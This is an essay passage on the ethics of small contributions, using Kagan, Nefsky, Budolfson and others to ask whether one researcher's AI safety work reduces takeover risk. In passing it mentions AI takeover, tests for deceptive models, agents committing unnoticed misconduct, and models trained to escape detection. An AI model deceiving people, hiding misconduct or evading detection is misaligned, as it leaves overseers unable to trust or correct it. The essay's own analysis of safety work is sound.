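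If takeover is very unlikely, making it less deadly is also worth little. At a probability of 1 per cent, the same reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Smaller losses then matter more. For example, if there is an even chance of an AI accident that would kill 100 million people, a precaution that cuts the toll by a thousandth saves 50,000 lives in expectation. MacAskill would add that people can still improve the future if humanity survives.

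A graded loss can also be beyond anyone's influence. If an AI's attitude to people depended on accidents of training that nobody could predict or control, a takeover could kill anywhere from zero to eight billion people, and no amount of effort would change the number. The graded picture raises the value of her work only if she can find a way to reduce the loss.

### Shares too small to notice

On the straight slope, every unit prevents its own small share of the loss. Philosophers who write about shopping and climate change have argued for decades about whether small contributions ever have this kind of effect.

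In the standard case, Parfit's thirsty men, each donor adds a pint to a water cart, which gives each man one more drop. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, distinguishes the amount of water in the cart from what matters, the men's suffering. Each pint increases the amount of water, but she doubts that it reduces anyone's suffering by itself.

Some philosophers think a donor should pour her pint anyway, because she would be doing her part in a joint effort. Nefsky replies that a donor who thinks her pint is useless will want to know how pouring it counts as doing her part. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, she could keep the water and hold up a supportive banner instead. Nefsky concludes that donors need some reason to think a pint could help. Likewise, telling a safety researcher that she belongs to a large movement would not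 answer her doubt that her work helps.

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the best-known defence of counting small chances. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't affect the farm, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold causes one extra chicken to suffer, in expectation. Kagan adds that if a series of triggers each causes only part of the harm, any one act is correspondingly more likely to set one off. This is why the hundred steps and the single threshold have equal expected value.

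Other cases seem to have no triggers. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each adding a current so small that the victim can't tell whether 777 or 778 switches are on. If no switch changes how he feels, no switch has any chance of hurting him, so calculating expected harm doesn't help. Kagan nonetheless concludes that some switch must make a difference, using the same Sorites reasoning as Nefsky's opponents.

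Nefsky answered Kagan in 2011 with her point about vague thresholds, in a passage that Vance (2025) quotes. Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whom Vance also quotes, apply the same idea to pleasure drives in SUVs, comparing a drive to a plucked hair that "makes no difference to a person's baldness". Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky found serious gaps in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion was wrong.

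How much this matters for AI depends on how a loss is distributed. On the straight slope in the table, one unit saves 800,000 particular people, and the line between life and death is sharp enough for most purposes. But if eight billion people would each lose all influence over their future, and one unit would let each of them keep a ten-thousandth of it, her contribution looks much like a drop of water.

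Kagan doubts that pain can increase imperceptibly, because pain is a feeling, but he finds imperceptible harm more plausible where something besides feelings matters. Influence could be such a thing, since a citizen whose vote counts for slightly less has lost something whether or not she notices. The same goes for a share of the world's resources, which people could in principle measure to any precision. Nefsky's objection is stronger against goals with vague boundaries, such as keeping a society free.

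*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) surveys the subject and divides the troublesome cases into those where a person has an extremely small chance of making a difference and those where she has a chance of making only a very small one. A safety researcher is in the position of a voter if catastrophe is a single threshold, and in the position of a donor whose pint of water is shared among many thirsty people if the loss is thinly spread.

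### Knowing how far away the threshold is

Kagan's customer has no idea how many chickens the butcher has sold. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that people often know much more than that. In his example, Richard sells paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

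Anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that a purchase has almost no chance of being the 18,001st. The chance would have to be about 1 in 5,000 for the expected effect to reach one shirt, and it is far lower. Averaging over all buyers would therefore overstate the effect, because it suggests that each purchase leads to about one more shirt. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack, such as meat that passes its date and becomes dog food. These buffers can be small, as long as people can rely on them.

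The chance of making a difference depends mostly on the distance between the expected total and the nearest threshold. Suppose the hundred steps came at every hundredth unit of safety effort, and the researcher knew that the total would end up between 4,030 and 4,070. Her unit would have no chance of reaching a step, although the average unit has a 1 per cent chance. Similarly, if she worked for a company whose managers had already decided to delay a product only for a severe flaw, one more report of a minor flaw would not delay it.

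A committee vote shows how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose eleven people vote independently on whether a company may release a new AI system. If each of the other ten is equally likely to vote either way, the eleventh vote decides the result about 25 per cent of the time. If each of them has a 90 per cent chance of voting for release, the eleventh vote decides the result about 0.15 per cent of the time. Since the stakes are the same in both cases, the expected value of the eleventh vote is about 165 times lower in the second.

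*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that buffers don't create the supposed paradox. Suppose a group wants Richard to print more shirts, which would take at least 2,001 more buyers than in his best month. If only 500 people are willing to help, the group can't succeed, so it makes sense to tell each of them not to bother. If 10,000 are willing, nobody can be confident that the buffer will hold. The advice to each person would then match the advice to the group. The post accepts that a willing person can still be stuck if she knows the others won't act, but it blames the others rather than the theory.

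Budolfson's objection is probably stronger against particular safety projects than against safety effort as a whole. Richard has years of sales records. Nobody has a comparable record of how much safety work it takes to prevent an AI takeover, because the world has never faced one, so a researcher can't be nearly as sure that she is far from the threshold. Yudkowsky claims to know that humanity is very far short of it. Someone who shared his confidence would have the same reason as Budolfson to expect little from one more unit of safety work, and would have to look for gains in log-odds or in preventing smaller losses.

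### A tonne of carbon and a year of safety work

Grading seems to work best for climate change, because every tonne of carbon dioxide goes into a single stock and the warming depends on the total. Broome (2024) states in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* that harm is roughly proportional to total emissions. If that is right, one more tonne does about the same harm wherever it comes from, and someone deciding whether to drive doesn't need to guess where the thresholds are.

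Broome concludes that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. According to Venkatesh, he puts the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at $1. Broome has also estimated, very tentatively, that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. So even with carbon, the harm one person does depends heavily on what other people do. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* objects that his argument proves too much and is hard to reconcile with his defence of carbon offsetting.

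Safety work has no obvious unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon. Researcher-years and dollars measure what people put in, and equal amounts can have very different effects. Two identical cars emit twice as much as one, but two teams that independently discover the same technique still produce only one technique. A single result that every company copies could be worth more than a thousand researcher-years of routine testing. And while the carbon from last year's driving is still in the air, a safety method that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's.

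Safety measures can also depend on one another. Nefsky describes a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. A ten-dollar bill buys two bars, so the last two dollars add to the money in the machine but do not help the starving hikers beside it. Similarly, a test that detects deceptive models can be useless if no company will act on the result. The year of research behind it would add to total safety effort but would not reduce the loss until a rule made companies use the test.

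One could use the probability of catastrophe as the common unit, as estimates in microdooms do. This is the right quantity for someone who cares about catastrophe, but nobody can measure it the way they measure carbon. Small reductions also don't simply add up when humanity has to survive many separate events, because the survival chances multiply.

Some safety work comes close to adding tonnes to a stock. Suppose a company has 10,000 records of what its AI agents did last month, and ten of them contain serious, unnoticed misconduct. A reviewer who reads one record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a problem, and one who reads 100 has about a 10 per cent chance. Twice as many reviewers would find about twice as many problems until they had read most of the records. If each problem could cause only limited harm, these reviewers could reasonably say that every hour counts. People looking for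 a flaw that all the agents share would not get this steady return, because only the first discovery would matter.

### Work that someone else would have done

Even on the straight slope, a researcher makes no difference if someone else would have supplied the same unit. The same problem arises in climate policy, where some governments cap total emissions and let companies trade permits. Venkatesh points out that when a household under such a scheme cuts its emissions, other firms can buy the permits its suppliers no longer need and emit the same amount instead. He thinks some of the benefit remains, since not all emissions require permits. But he expects a one-tonne cut to usually reduce the total by less than a tonne, so the expected harm of the SUV drive is probably below $1.

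A fixed number of jobs can work like a cap on emissions. If an organisation has the money for 20 safety researchers and 200 good people apply, one more good applicant mostly changes who gets the jobs. Someone who pays for a twenty-first researcher changes the total, much as environmentalists do when they buy emission permits and never use them.

How much a researcher adds by taking a job depends on what the runner-up would do. Suppose she would produce 100 units in the job, the runner-up would produce 90, and she would leave the field if she turned it down.

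| What the runner-up does if the researcher takes the job | Total if she takes it | Total if she declines | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the field | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, and produces 60 | 160 | 90 | 70 |

The researcher's own output is 100 units in both rows, so it is a poor measure of the difference she makes. If the runner-up were the better candidate and would otherwise leave the field, taking the job would do harm. Greaves and colleagues describe a parallel case in which Jacinta sees a child drowning and jumps in quickly because she wants to be the rescuer, although Abdullah is standing beside her and would do it better. She can count the rescue as hers, but she has made the child's survival less likely.

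Venkatesh complicates the case of George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons, by pointing out that another chemist might pursue the work more dangerously than George would. The same point can make a safety job more valuable than it looks. If an AI company will certainly hire someone to approve new releases, and the runner-up would approve almost anything, a careful person may do a lot of good by taking the job.

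Pre-emption is hardest to avoid in all-or-nothing decisions. A company releases a model on a given day or delays, and a parliament passes a bill or rejects it. Suppose two auditors report the same flaw in a model, and either report alone would delay its release. Neither auditor makes a difference, because the other's report would have caused the delay anyway, although the company would have released the model if neither had reported the flaw. The same holds even if the flaw would have caused only a limited loss. The graded picture concerns the size of the harm, and the decision that prevents the harm can still be all-or-nothing.

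But nobody knows in advance that both auditors will succeed. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw, together they have a 96 per cent chance. The second auditor adds 16 percentage points, a fifth of what she would add by working alone. That can still matter a great deal if the flaw is dangerous. Backup work looks wasteful whenever the first safeguard holds, and an auditor who wanted to be sure of making a difference would avoid it.

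A contribution can also count by making a decision happen sooner. If the second auditor's report would have arrived a month after the first, the first report keeps people from using a dangerous model for that month. Whether that matters depends on what could go wrong in that time.

Companies, like individuals, face pre-emption. Venkatesh cites the philosopher Iris Marion Young's example of a clothing manufacturer that would lose business to a harsher rival if it improved its workers' conditions, so workers as a whole would be no better off. Similarly, if an AI company delays a risky product, a competitor may release one like it. Venkatesh thinks the answer to such cases is likely to be political and collective. For AI, this might mean a rule that binds every developer, so that no other company can do what a careful one refuses to do. But anyone who campaigns for the rule faces a threshold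 again, because it needs enough votes in parliament to pass.

### When a contribution does harm

All these calculations assume that the work helps. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to improve the long-term future are hard to predict and prone to backfire. Following Greaves, he distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes people have no reason to think an act's unforeseen effects will be good rather than bad, and can ignore them. In harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, they have substantial reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. A politician deciding whether to go to war is in that position. A researcher deciding whether to publish a new way of catching deceptive models may be too, since developers could use it to find such models and others could use it to train models that escape detection.

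Friederich suggests asking how easily a change in circumstances would break the link between an act and its effect. Flicking a switch lights a lamp under almost any conditions. Helping an old lady across the road might delay traffic in a way that leads two strangers to meet and have a child, but only if countless other things happen in a particular way. Correcting a fault in a widely used AI system is more like flicking the switch. The effect of an essay that aims to change how governments think about AI in twenty years may depend on many more circumstances, so the researcher has less reason to trust her forecast of it.

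A graded picture changes what such a mistake means for the person who makes it. Suppose her unit of work has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm.

| Loss curve | Chance that she causes deaths | Deaths if she does | Expected lives saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single threshold | 1 in 25,000 | Eight billion | 160,000 |
| A straight slope | 40% | 800,000 | 160,000 |

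The expected gain is again the same. But someone who turned to the graded picture because it guaranteed that her work would matter now has a 40 per cent chance of causing 800,000 deaths. With a single threshold, she would almost certainly have done no harm. If she is averse to doing harm, as many people are, the straight slope may trouble her more than the threshold did. She can lower the 40 per cent risk by choosing work whose effects she can check within months, such as reviewing agents' records or correcting faults in systems already in use.
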